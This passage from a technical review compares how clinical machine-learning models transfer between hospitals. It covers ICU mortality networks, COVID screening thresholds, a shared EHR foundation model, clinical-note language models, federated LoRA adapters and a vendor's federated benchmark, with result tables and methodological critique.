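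The study did not repeat the analysis by time for the local-only models, so it shows the small advantage of starting from the Boston model only at the end of the stay, when a prediction is least useful.

### Missing inputs and changed scales

The Amsterdam database had no index of existing illnesses, which the Boston model expected as an input. Bern's lacked that index, one drug dose and all three inputs for the type of admission. Pardo and colleagues filled each gap with a constant, such as Boston's average. Retraining can adjust a network for a constant input, but the as-is model still processes it as a real measurement. The missing inputs are unlikely to explain the failure in Amsterdam, since the as-is model did best in Bern, where five were missing.

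A less visible difference concerns scaling. Networks train better when all inputs cover a similar range, so software rescales them first. In the 2025 version of PADS, each value x became

(x − min) / (max − min),

with the minimum and maximum taken from the training data. Suppose blood pressure ranges from 10 to 150 in one hospital and from 40 to 150 in another. A reading of 65 becomes 0.39 in the first hospital and 0.23 in the second. A network trained in the first would treat 0.23 as a pressure of about 42, which would mean a patient in severe shock.

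In the 2026 comparison, the as-is model kept Boston's scaling, while every retrained model used scaling computed from the local data. The rise from 0.489 to 0.974 in Amsterdam therefore reflects both new weights and new scaling. When only the final layers were retrained, the frozen LSTM layer also received inputs on a scale it had not trained with, which may have worsened the results. The effect of the scaling change could be small, because the researchers first cut off extreme values at the same limits everywhere. Running Boston's weights with local scaling would have shown how much of the rise came from scaling alone.

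Pardo and colleagues checked that the inputs had the same units and clinical meaning, and they attribute the failure in Amsterdam to different patients and ways of measuring. But in *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained on private records in Seoul on the same Amsterdam database. It scored 0.870 without retraining and with the scaling from Seoul unchanged. Their model used more inputs and predicted death within 24 hours, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, a model trained elsewhere could evidently make useful predictions for the Amsterdam patients.

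Amsterdam was also where the as-is discharge model did best. No single measure of how much a hospital differs from the Boston one can predict how well every model will transfer.

### COVID-19 screening in four NHS trusts

Full fine-tuning requires the model's weights and someone who can train them, neither of which is needed to change the cut-off at which a risk counts as a positive result. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared the two approaches in four trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS).

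Yang, Soltan and Clifton trained neural networks to predict from blood tests and vital signs which emergency patients had COVID-19. They trained a model on each of four hospital trusts' private records, then used it at the other three trusts as-is, with a new threshold, or after fine-tuning all its weights at a low learning rate. They set the new threshold to detect about 85% of the infected patients in a local validation set. For comparison, they also trained a local-only model at each trust.

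The AUROCs below are averages over the ready-made models from the other trusts. The last two columns give sensitivity, the share of infected patients the model detected.

| Trust | AUROC: as-is | AUROC: fine-tuned | AUROC: local-only | Sensitivity: as-is | Sensitivity: new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 |
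| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

In Portsmouth and Birmingham, the as-is models ranked patients fairly well but missed about three in ten infected patients because their thresholds were too high. Lowering the threshold fixed much of this problem, though it also causes more false alarms. It can't change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. For a hospital that can't obtain the weights, a new threshold is an easy and effective correction, but setting it still requires some local patients with known results.

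The as-is models did much better here than the Boston mortality model did in Amsterdam, but "as-is" refers to a different procedure here. Yang, Soltan and Clifton assumed that a hospital would have no access to the original scaling, so they scaled each trust's test data by that trust's own averages, even when using a model as is. This removes differences caused by laboratories' equipment, but it can also hide real differences in illness, because the average patient in every hospital is scaled to zero, however sick that patient is.

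Local-only models had the highest AUROC at three of the four trusts. But they used all of the training data, while fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it used only a random half, to imitate a hospital with little data. The results therefore can't show which method would do better with equal amounts.

Bedfordshire, where fine-tuning beat local-only training, had by far the fewest patients. Its local-only model trained on 705 people, 85 of them infected, and fine-tuning on half as many gave a higher score. This is what one would expect if a ready-made model helps most where data are scarce. But the test set contained only 29 infected patients, and the 95% interval for the local-only score runs from 0.826 to 0.978, so chance could easily account for the difference. Bedfordshire's model was the worst of the four starting points for the other trusts, probably because it had trained on so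 few people.

### Hospitals with fewer patients

Every database in the PADS study had thousands of local stays to train on, which favours training alone. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) shows what happens with fewer stays by comparing as-is models with local-only models trained on between 5% and 100% of the local data. It tests three kinds of network on four pairs of databases, drawn from the same Boston, Bern and American collections. In ten of the twelve combinations, the local-only model was ahead of the as-is model by the time it had 10% of the local data. In one of the other two, it needed half.

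A fine-tuned model is harder to beat. In *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025), a larger model pre-trained on the Boston records and fine-tuned on 30% of the local data beat training from scratch on all the local data, both in Bern and on another public collection. It did not in eICU, which was several times larger.

But eICU is large only because it pools many hospitals, which Pardo and colleagues treated as one participant. Divided among the 208 hospitals in the full database, the 62,265 training stays in the PADS study would come to about 300 stays and roughly 20 deaths per hospital. A single hospital with so little data would have far more reason to start from Boston's mortality model than the difference between 0.950 and 0.955 suggests.

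## A patient-record model reused by other hospitals

A hospital with 20 deaths in its training data has good reason to borrow a mortality model. But the small supervised models moved between intensive-care units each make only one kind of prediction, so the hospital would need separate models to predict readmissions and dangerous blood results. It could instead borrow one large model that has learned how medical records usually develop, and train a very small local model on top of it for each prediction.

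Stanford researchers trained CLMBR-T-base, a model with 141 million weights, on the private records of 2.57 million patients and released the weights. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested it on private records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database.

### Learning from records without labels

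A hospital's database stores each diagnosis, drug, procedure and laboratory test as a code with a time, so a patient's history is a sequence of codes x₁, x₂ and so on. In *pre-training*, the model goes through these histories and predicts each code from the ones before it. The loss for one step is

−log p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t).

The loss is 1.61 if the model gave the next code a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave it a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to label the data, because the record already contains the next code. The Stanford records held about 1.8 billion events, according to *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. The model can take in 496 codes at a time.

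The finished model turns a patient's history into a list of 768 numbers, R. For each prediction, the hospital fits a logistic regression to its own labelled patients:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·R + b)).

That leaves 769 parameters to fit, the 768 weights in w and the constant b. Fitting them trains a new output layer on frozen features, so even the as-is Stanford model has a small part trained on local data.

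A hospital can also start from the 141 million Stanford weights and adapt them by repeating the next-code exercise on its own records. This *continued pre-training* is a form of fine-tuning that needs no labels. Guo and colleagues then froze the adapted model and fitted the same small regressions on top. They did not fine-tune the large model on the labels, though doing so might have improved it further.

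They compared these models with two kinds of model trained only on local data. One was a foundation model with the same design as Stanford's, but trained from random weights on up to 1.6 million patients in Toronto or 290,000 in Boston. The other was gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees used counts of each code in the last day, the week before that and the rest of the patient's history.

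### Eight predictions at two hospitals

Three of the eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other five were to predict dangerous blood results: very low glucose, sodium, haemoglobin or platelets, and very high potassium. The models made each prediction at midnight on the day of admission, or on the day of discharge for readmission. This is a harder and more useful test than predicting death from the last 48 hours of a stay.

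There were 37,960 patients in Toronto, with a median age of 7, and 44,055 in Boston, with a median age of 56. These are the AUROCs averaged over the eight tasks, with all the training labels:

| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, local-only | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, as-is | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pre-training | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Local foundation model | 0.900 | 0.850 |

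The as-is Stanford model's lead over the tree models could be due to chance at both hospitals, but the lead after continued pre-training was statistically significant. With this much data, continued pre-training produced a model equally accurate to the local foundation model trained from scratch, and took 70% less training time in Toronto and 58% less in Boston.

Nearly half of the Stanford model's average gain over the trees in Toronto came from one task, very low sodium, where the trees scored 0.783 and the model scored 0.957 after continued pre-training. Only 92 children had the condition, so the test set held about 14 of them, and the interval for the trees' score runs from 0.579 to 0.957. The average gain across the other seven tasks was about 0.03.

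The Stanford models' predicted risks were also closer to the observed rates, differing by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 1.5 for the trees. The gap matters because most of the outcomes affect fewer than 7% of patients, though a hospital could correct the trees' risks by recalibrating them on local records.

### What 128 labels can do

The borrowed model helped most when labels were scarce. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with between 2 and 1,024 labelled patients, half of them with the outcome where there were enough cases. The preprint of the study, *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), gives the average AUROCs:

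| Labelled patients | Toronto: trees | Toronto: as-is | Toronto: continued | Boston: trees | Boston: as-is | Boston: continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.651 | 0.704 |
| 32 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |

With 128 labels, less than 1% of the labelled data, the model with continued pre-training came within 0.01 of the trees trained on every label (0.855 and 0.807). In Boston, the as-is model's lead over the trees had disappeared by 512 labels but returned when both used the full set.

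A hospital would need more than 128 labelled patients. To choose the settings of each small model, Guo and colleagues used the full validation set, which in Toronto adds about 5,700 labelled patients. They assumed that hospitals would have larger labelled sets for evaluation anyway. Rare outcomes also require searching through many more patients. Finding 64 children with very low sodium would take nearly all of the roughly 26,600 patients in Toronto's training set, whereas finding 64 long stays would take about 400.

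For these eight tasks, the labels are already in the database, so a hospital has little reason to use only 128 of them. Needing fewer labels would matter more for a diagnosis that doctors have to confirm by reading each record.

### How many local records replace Stanford's

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of unlabelled records available for pre-training but kept all the labels. The as-is Stanford model, which uses none of these records, scored 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston.

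| Share of local records | Toronto: continued | Toronto: local foundation model | Boston: continued | Boston: local foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.879 | 0.794 | 0.828 | 0.761 |
| 1% | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| 5% | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| 20% | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| 40% | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| 80% | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

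At both hospitals, starting from the Stanford model no longer helped by the time the local model had 20% of the records. Beyond that, neither starting point was consistently better, so there was no sign of negative transfer on average. With very few records, continued pre-training did almost nothing, and the hospital might as well have used the Stanford model unchanged.

In Toronto, the local foundation model outperformed the as-is Stanford model when trained on 20% of the records, or roughly 320,000 patients, but the difference was statistically clear only at 80%. In Boston, it did so at 5%, or about 14,500 patients. Boston needed far fewer patients, probably because their records were much longer, averaging about 620 coded events per patient in the training data, compared with about 60 in Toronto. Measured in events, the crossover points are much closer, falling between 10 and 20 million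 in Toronto and between 2 and 9 million in Boston.

Guo and colleagues conclude that continued pre-training needs 60% to 90% less patient data than building a local foundation model. The range comes from the smallest share of records at which continued pre-training was not significantly worse than a local model trained on all of them, which was 10% in Toronto and 40% in Boston. The saving is real, but "the same performance" is a generous description of the 90% result, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. With 10% of Toronto's records, continued pre-training scored 0.887, compared with 0.900 for the local model trained on all of them, and a local model trained on the same 10% scored only 0.012 lower than continued pre-training.

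### Long stays

The trees beat every other model at predicting long stays at both hospitals. In Toronto they scored 0.866, while the model with continued pre-training scored 0.839. In Boston the scores were 0.831 and 0.823.

The foundation models probably did worse than the trees at predicting long stays because they compressed each patient's history into 768 numbers before seeing the task. The trees could search tens of thousands of code counts for whatever predicted a long stay. They also had plenty of labels to learn from, since long stays were by far the most common outcome at both hospitals. Length of stay depends partly on how a hospital manages its beds, so differences between Stanford and the other hospitals may have contributed. They can't be the whole explanation, because the foundation models trained only on local records also did worse than the trees (0.847 in Toronto and 0.826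 in Boston).

If compression is the problem, fine-tuning all the weights on the labels might solve it. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested full fine-tuning at Columbia University's hospital in New York, using three locally pre-trained models and three tasks where at least one of the models had trailed simpler methods. Even with 100,000 labelled examples, fine-tuning did not consistently close the gap.

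Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, later applied the Stanford model unchanged to 81,371 admissions in Pavia, Italy, and trained small local models on its features. The best of these predicted length of stay slightly better than the best model based on code counts. It explained 70.5% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) compared with 68.5%, and its typical error was 3.0 days compared with 3.2. Much of that accuracy came from information about the type of ward, since a model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions explained about half of the variation. Within the rehabilitation and oncology departments, code counts did slightly better than the Stanford features.

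### Why records from adults helped with children

The Stanford model was trained on records from both Stanford's main hospital and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, though Guo and colleagues don't give the share of children. Its success in Toronto is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on adults can work for children.

In a better test, they used the foundation model trained on adult records from Boston as-is in Toronto. It averaged about 0.85 over the eight tasks, level with the local trees. Continued pre-training on the Toronto records raised this to about 0.89. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes a similar result from another study, in which a model pre-trained on adults averaged 0.90 on children's outcomes, compared with 0.87 for a logistic regression trained on children.

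The model presumably learns some things from adults that apply at any age, such as which tests doctors order for a deteriorating patient. The Boston model was furthest behind the trees on long stays (0.797 against 0.866), where local practice matters most.

Transfer in the other direction was worse. The Toronto model averaged about 0.78 on Boston's adults, below the local trees, even though it was trained on more than five times as many patients as the Boston model. A model may learn less from children's records because they are short. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the age difference, but it suggests that a coordinator should not judge a starting model by how many patients it was trained on.

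### Codes the model does not know

The Stanford model has a fixed vocabulary of codes and drops any code outside it. As a result, it processed 50.9% fewer events than the local foundation model in Toronto and 30.9% fewer in Boston. Continued pre-training adjusts the weights but adds no codes, so the adapted model dropped the same codes.

It still matched local models that could use every code. Much of the missing information was probably redundant for these eight tasks, or else the larger Stanford training set made up for it. The missing codes might matter more for other uses. *Clin-JEPA* reports that in one set of intensive-care records, 83.1% of laboratory events had a match in the Stanford vocabulary, but only 12.6% of vital signs and 4.8% of medication events did. A model that misses nearly every medication change would be a poor basis for hour-by-hour predictions.

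A hospital can replace some of the codes that the model doesn't cover with more general codes that it does. Nicora and colleagues did this in Pavia, going up at most three levels of generality. They found matches for 98% of diagnosis codes and 69% of laboratory codes, but only 36% of drug codes.

The coordinator can also align the codes of different health systems before training. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model of similar size trained this way on other health systems' records. When tested on Stanford's patients with few labeled examples, it beat the model trained at Stanford at nearly every number of examples.

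Matching codes doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer. Jeanselme and colleagues used a different Stanford model at Columbia, freezing it and training a local logistic regression on top, much as Guo and colleagues had done. Across their tasks, it did worse than both a locally pre-trained model of the same design and simpler local methods. Columbia's records average 118.4 distinct events per patient per year and Stanford's 28.6, so Columbia's are about four times as dense as the records the model was trained on. Jeanselme and colleagues tested only one borrowed model and did not try continued pre-training, which had turned a possible advantage into a clear one in Toronto and Boston. Columbia also had about 6.7 million patients of its own, which few hospitals could match.

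The researchers had hoped to test a second released model, but its documentation didn't give the units for the laboratory measurements. Without those units, a hospital may be unable to use the model even if it can download the weights.

### Clinical notes instead of codes

Doctors' notes avoid the problem of missing codes because a language model can process any text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pre-trained a model called NYUTron to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone Health, a group of hospitals in New York. They then fine-tuned all 109 million weights on discharge notes labelled by whether the patient returned within 30 days.

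NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUROC of 0.75, while a network of the same kind that started from random weights needed about 100,000. But models pre-trained on web pages, books and biomedical papers did only about as well as the network that started from random weights, so pre-training on general medical text was no substitute for pre-training on clinical notes.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model whose pre-training had included notes from the University of Florida. With 1,000 labelled examples, NYUTron did better, but results varied widely between runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew, and with all 392,336 the Florida model scored 0.801 and NYUTron 0.799. The Florida model had a different design and was also pre-trained on web text and research papers. Still, a hospital with plenty of labels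 can apparently start from another hospital's model without losing performance, and Jiang and colleagues recommend this to hospitals without much computing power.

They also tested whether the labels should be local, using two hospitals in the same group, Brooklyn and Manhattan. Models predicted each hospital's readmissions better after fine-tuning on that hospital's labelled notes than on the other's, regardless of which notes they had been pre-trained on. This was true for Brooklyn even though it had only 113,275 labelled notes and Manhattan had 296,519.

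The result can reverse when the imbalance is larger. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Lang1, a newer family of models, on 80 billion word fragments from NYU's records and 627 billion from the internet. They compared the billion-weight version to Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's general model of similar size. They fine-tuned each model to predict readmission, either on NYU's notes or on notes from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston data, and tested all of them in Boston.

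Lang1 did 1.2 points better when fine-tuned on the local notes, but Llama did 2.5 points better when fine-tuned on the notes from New York. A Boston hospital that starts from Llama would therefore get better results from the version fine-tuned in New York, used as-is, than from one fine-tuned on its own patients' notes.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels. NYU had up to 362,259 labelled notes for training, and Boston had about 37,000. Readmissions were also rarer in the Boston data, so the gap in positive examples was even wider, roughly 40,000 to 2,200. Llama had to learn both how doctors write and what predicts a readmission from the labelled notes, and Boston may have had too few for that. Lang1 had already learned how doctors write from unlabelled notes.

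A hospital could normally use both datasets by taking the model fine-tuned in New York and continuing to train it on its own notes, but the reported comparison didn't include that combination.

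## Language-model adapters for reading clinical notes

A hospital with few labelled notes can train a model first on labels from elsewhere and then on its own. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large language models, taking the outside labels from public biomedical texts. It also averaged the adapters from three sites and measured the effect of averaging separately from the effect of the public labels.

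Sharing adapters instead of whole models reduces the amount of data each site has to send. In the study by Cao and colleagues, each site sends an adapter of about 15 megabytes for a model of roughly 18 gigabytes. Hatfaludi and Serban (2025), in *Foundational Models and Federated Learning*, reviewed 42 methods and found a slight shift from training large models jointly towards adapting already trained ones, probably because of rising training costs and techniques such as LoRA.

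### The task and the score

Doctors record much of what they know about a patient in free text, which a database can't easily search. *Named-entity recognition* finds every mention of a problem, test, drug or treatment. *Relation extraction* starts from one of these mentions and finds the words that qualify it, using 16 labels such as strength, frequency and negation.

In the sentence "Denies chest pain, continues metoprolol 25 mg twice daily," the first task should return "chest pain" as a problem and "metoprolol" as a drug. Given "metoprolol", the second task should return "25 mg" as a strength and "twice daily" as a frequency. Given "chest pain", it should return "Denies" as a negation; otherwise the system records a symptom the patient doesn't have.

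The score for both tasks is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct items that the model returned, FP the wrong ones and FN the ones it missed. If a note contains ten terms and the model returns eight, six of them correct, F1 is 12/(12 + 2 + 4), or 66.7 on a scale of 100. Only exact matches count. A model that returns "severe chest pain" where the annotators marked "chest pain" has one wrong item and one missed item.

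### Three copies of one public adapter

Cao and colleagues used two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about nine and eight billion parameters. The three simulated sites were MIMIC-III, the older release of the Boston records, with 4,260 training records for named entities; MTSamples, a collection of sample medical transcripts, with 5,211; and UT Physicians, a medical practice in Texas, with 135,716. They used a fourth set of notes, from a 2010 research challenge called i2b2, only for testing.

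1. The coordinator trains an adapter on six public collections, mostly abstracts of research papers with labelled diseases, chemicals and proteins. The collections supply 11 small tasks, and the coordinator uses only 16 documents or similar units from each, over 2,000 updates.
2. Each site downloads this adapter and continues training its copy on its own notes, while the large model stays fixed.
3. The server averages the three adapters with equal weight. It averages the products BA, which can have a rank of up to 48, and keeps the 16 strongest directions so that the result is as small as the original.

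For comparison, the sites went through the same steps with new, unprepared adapters. Every score is an average over nine runs.

The simulation is easier than real life in one respect, because all four sets of notes are annotated under a single scheme, developed for *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024). Real hospitals might disagree about what counts as a "treatment", much as Stanford's raters disagreed with Leuven's about freezing of gait.

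### What the public labels add

The table gives F1 for named entities, averaged over the three sites. The local scores come from testing each site's adapter on that site's own notes, before the adapters were averaged.

| Model, training steps per site | Local, unprepared | Local, public start | Averaged, unprepared | Averaged, public start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 | 48.5 | 61.8 | 50.5 | 65.3 |
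| Qwen, 60 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, 120 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama, 30 | 42.6 | 56.4 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama, 60 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 55.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama, 120 | 66.7 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 70.9 |

After 30 steps, the public start had raised local scores by 13.2 points for Qwen and 13.8 for Llama, without federation. By 120 steps, the gains had fallen to 2.1 and 4.8 points.

Cao and colleagues trained the averaged adapters for longer. The public start raised Qwen's score by 14.8 points and Llama's by 18.7 at 30 steps, but by only 0.8 and 1.1 points at 480. Interpolating between the scores suggests that the public start put an adapter roughly 50 steps ahead early in training, or about 400 labelled examples.

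Most of the early gain came from finding terms that the adapter missed without the public start. At 30 steps, the averaged Qwen adapter found 61% of the terms with the public start and 43% without it. The public start also raised scores on the i2b2 notes, which no site had trained on, by 14.8 and 15.9 points at 30 steps.

The public adapter was of little use without clinical training, scoring 26.2 on Qwen. Qwen with no adapter scored 4.7, probably more because of formatting errors than a lack of medical knowledge. The model had to return a strictly formatted list with the exact words of each term and which occurrence in the text they referred to, and a badly formatted reply counted as missing every term. Some of what the adapter learned from public texts may therefore be the answer format. Training it instead on newspaper articles with labelled people and places would show how much the medical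 content matters, but Cao and colleagues did not try this.

In a more elaborate preparation for Qwen, the coordinator simulates the later steps by training temporary adapters on different public tasks, averaging them and adjusting the shared adapter to suit the result. The model then scored 37.9 before any clinical training, well above 26.2. After 30 steps of clinical training the advantage was gone (64.8 against 65.3), and the preparation had taken 5.6 times as much computing. As with the muscle sensors, the score before local training was a poor guide to how good a starting point the model would be.

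### Relations that the public data lack

The public labels helped less with relation extraction. They improved Qwen's averaged adapter by 10.6 points at 30 steps, 1.7 at 120 and 0.4 at 240. At 480 steps the public start was 0.3 points behind, which could be chance. On the MIMIC-III notes, it was 2.2 points behind, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4, so it probably did some harm there.

The likely reason is that the public and clinical labels differ. The public collections mark diseases and drugs, which are close to the clinical categories "problem" and "drug", but most of their relations are of other kinds, such as which drugs interact or which chemicals cause a disease. Only one of the five public relation tasks, linking a test to its result, closely resembles any of the 16 clinical labels. The participants had to learn the rest from their own notes. By 480 steps, an adapter with no public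 training to unlearn did at least as well as one that started from the public data.

Llama kept a lead of 1.7 points at 480 steps, so the pattern isn't universal. Its large relative gain at 30 steps, from 6.7 to 15.6, has no practical value because both scores are far too low to use.

For relations, a second round of averaging mattered more than the public start. Qwen adapters without the public start scored 76.6 when they trained for 240 steps, were averaged, and then trained for another 240. Adapters with the public start scored 73.0 after a single round of 480 steps. Cao and colleagues didn't run two rounds with the public start on this task, so it isn't known whether a second round would have helped those adapters too.

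### What averaging adds

After 30 training steps, averaging raised the named-entity score of adapters with the public start by 3.6 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Llama. After 120 steps, the differences were +0.2 and −0.7, neither distinguishable from zero. For adapters without the public start, averaging gave no reliable gain at any of the three training lengths, and it made Qwen slightly worse at 120 steps.

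Even the gain at 30 steps is uncertain. The nine runs used only three public adapters, and a stricter calculation that counts the runs as three independent trials gives intervals that include zero. For the gain from the public start, the same calculation gives intervals that exclude zero.

The effect of averaging also differed widely between sites. With Llama at 60 steps, averaging raised the score on MIMIC-III by 11.0 points and lowered it at UT Physicians by 1.5. That loss could be chance, but at 120 steps the averaged adapter scored 71.4 at UT Physicians and the site's own adapter scored 75.5, a loss of 4.1 points with an interval from 1.6 to 7.3. UT Physicians had by far the most labelled records, so it had the least need of help from the other sites.

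The 11-point gain on MIMIC-III seems to come from correcting bad training runs. The local Llama adapter there scored 57.5 after 30 steps, 55.2 after 60 and 69.2 after 120. The drop and the 14-point jump after it suggest that some runs had gone wrong at 60 steps, and that averaging with two better-trained adapters corrected the problem. Training for another 60 steps also corrected it. Qwen's score had no such dip, and averaging raised it by only 2.0 points on the same notes.

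More complicated averaging didn't help. Cao and colleagues tried weighting the sites by their validation results and averaging the matrices A and B separately, but the mean score changed by at most 0.27 points. The main federated method they compared against, from *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), does both and starts from unprepared adapters. With one round each, it scored slightly below the plain average of unprepared adapters.

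A site could also train the averaged adapter further on its own notes, which might give UT Physicians the benefits of both averaging and local training. The study didn't test this.

### Continue the public adapter or freeze it

Freezing the public adapter and training a second one beside it sounds like the safer choice, because local training can't then overwrite what the coordinator taught. If W is a weight matrix of the large model and P is the public adapter's contribution, the two options are:

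- continue: W + C, where C starts as P and changes with training
- freeze: W + P + R, where R starts at zero and P never changes

At 30 steps, freezing the public adapter lost nearly all the benefit of starting from it. The averaged Qwen adapter scored 65.3 when the sites kept training the public adapter, 52.1 when they froze it, and 50.5 when they started without it. For Llama, the scores were 60.5, 44.0 and 41.8. At 480 steps, continued training scored only 0.8 points higher than freezing for Qwen and 1.0 higher for Llama.

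Cao and colleagues explain that training a public adapter further on clinical examples can change what it learned from public texts, while freezing the adapter preserves what it learned and requires a separate correction. For example, a public adapter that marks every protein has to stop doing so when the only categories are problem, test, drug and treatment.

The slow early growth of LoRA adapters may be another reason. B starts at zero in a new adapter, so the first update can change only B, and the product BA grows slowly. With the optimiser in this study, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.0001 for clinical training. Thirty updates can take an entry of B from zero to only about 0.003. The public adapter had 2,000 updates at a tenth of that rate, enough to reach about 0.02. The second adapter has to start with B at zero, just as an unprepared one does,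 which would explain why the two did about equally well at 30 steps and why the gap almost closed later.

If this is right, a higher learning rate might have helped the unprepared and frozen versions catch up sooner. All versions used the same rate in clinical training, so some of the 13 to 14 points at 30 steps may reflect a slow start that a participant could fix by raising the rate, without any public data.

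### Training steps are not labelled notes

Each step used eight examples, so 30 steps covered 240 records, about 6% of the MIMIC-III training set and 0.2% of the UT Physicians set. Even 480 steps covered only 3,840 records, less than one pass through the smallest set, so every site stopped training before using all its labeled records.

The experiment therefore measures how much a public adapter helps a hospital that can't train for long, but training time is seldom the main constraint. On one data-centre GPU, 30 steps took about four minutes per site for Qwen and under a minute for Llama. At the same speed, 480 steps would take about an hour for Qwen and a quarter of an hour for Llama. A hospital that already has 3,840 labelled records and a suitable machine could get almost all of the benefit by training for longer.

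A hospital with only 240 labelled records, by contrast, can train on them many times. Repeated passes would probably improve both kinds of adapter, but nobody has measured how much of the 13-point gap would remain. The public start should matter most here, because someone has to read and label every extra note.

All of the scores also had room to improve. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, older and smaller than either model here, scored 83.8 on MIMIC-III and 86.0 on MTSamples by exact match. The averaged Qwen adapter with the public start reached 77.1 and 79.9 after 480 steps. The scoring rules may differ slightly, but the gap suggests that a hospital should keep training well past the point where the public start stops mattering.

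Cao and colleagues trained no model from scratch on a single site's notes. Even the "unprepared" local adapter is added to a language model already trained on a vast amount of public text. Training eight billion weights from scratch on a few thousand records would be hopeless, so a more realistic comparison is a small language model that the hospital fine-tunes for this one task. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* includes such a model, Bio_ClinicalBERT, but Cao and colleagues do not.

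### A benchmark in which federation always wins

A benchmark from May 2026 appears to contradict the weak results for averaging. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Sherpa.ai compared adapters trained at single institutions, through federated learning and on pooled data. Sherpa.ai sells the federated-learning platform it used for the whole benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

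The data were two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and two sets of financial texts to classify as positive, negative or neutral, FPB and FiQA-SA. The researchers divided each training set among five simulated institutions. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Cao and colleagues used:

| Dataset | Single institution | Federated | Pooled data |
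|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 57.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| MedMCQA | 54.7 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| FPB | 61.2 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| FiQA-SA | 77.1 | 91.0 | 89.7 |

The best medical model, II-Medical-8B, scored 65.9, 71.4 and 74.0 on MedQA in the same three settings. Federated training beat the average single institution in all 96 combinations of model, adapter type and dataset. Each combination used only one random seed, so chance could account for differences of a point or two between federated and pooled training, but not for gaps of 14 to 23 points.

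The way the researchers divided the data might explain why the single-institution models did worse than the averaged one. They gave each institution a different mix of labels, and for the exam questions the label is the letter of the correct answer, so one institution's answers might be mostly A and another's mostly C. If A is correct for 60% of an institution's questions, a model that guesses A whenever it is unsure would be right 60% of the time on those questions, but only about 25% of the time on a test where the four letters are equally common. The researchers scored every model on the same test set, so the single-institution models lost accuracy from whatever bias they had picked up. Averaging five adapters with different biases cancels much of that bias.

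Real hospitals differ in their patients and their writing, but not in how often each letter marks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Uneven sentiment labels are more realistic, since one bank may well see more bad news than another.

Results for IA3, a much smaller adapter, fit this explanation. IA3 trains about one eightieth as many weights as LoRA on this Llama model, so it has less capacity to fit a local bias. On FiQA-SA, Qwen3-4B with LoRA scored 65.5 when trained at single institutions and 88.5 with federated training. With IA3, the scores were 85.4 and 85.9. The gain from federation shrank from 23 points to half a point because the local models were so much better. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. When Qwen3-8B was trained at single institutions, IA3 did much worse than LoRA.

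Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues do not report how the downloaded models scored before fine-tuning, so we cannot tell whether the single institutions' models learned too little or whether training on lopsided data made them worse. If training made them worse, an institution could avoid much of the loss by training less or by balancing its examples.

### What would reconcile the two

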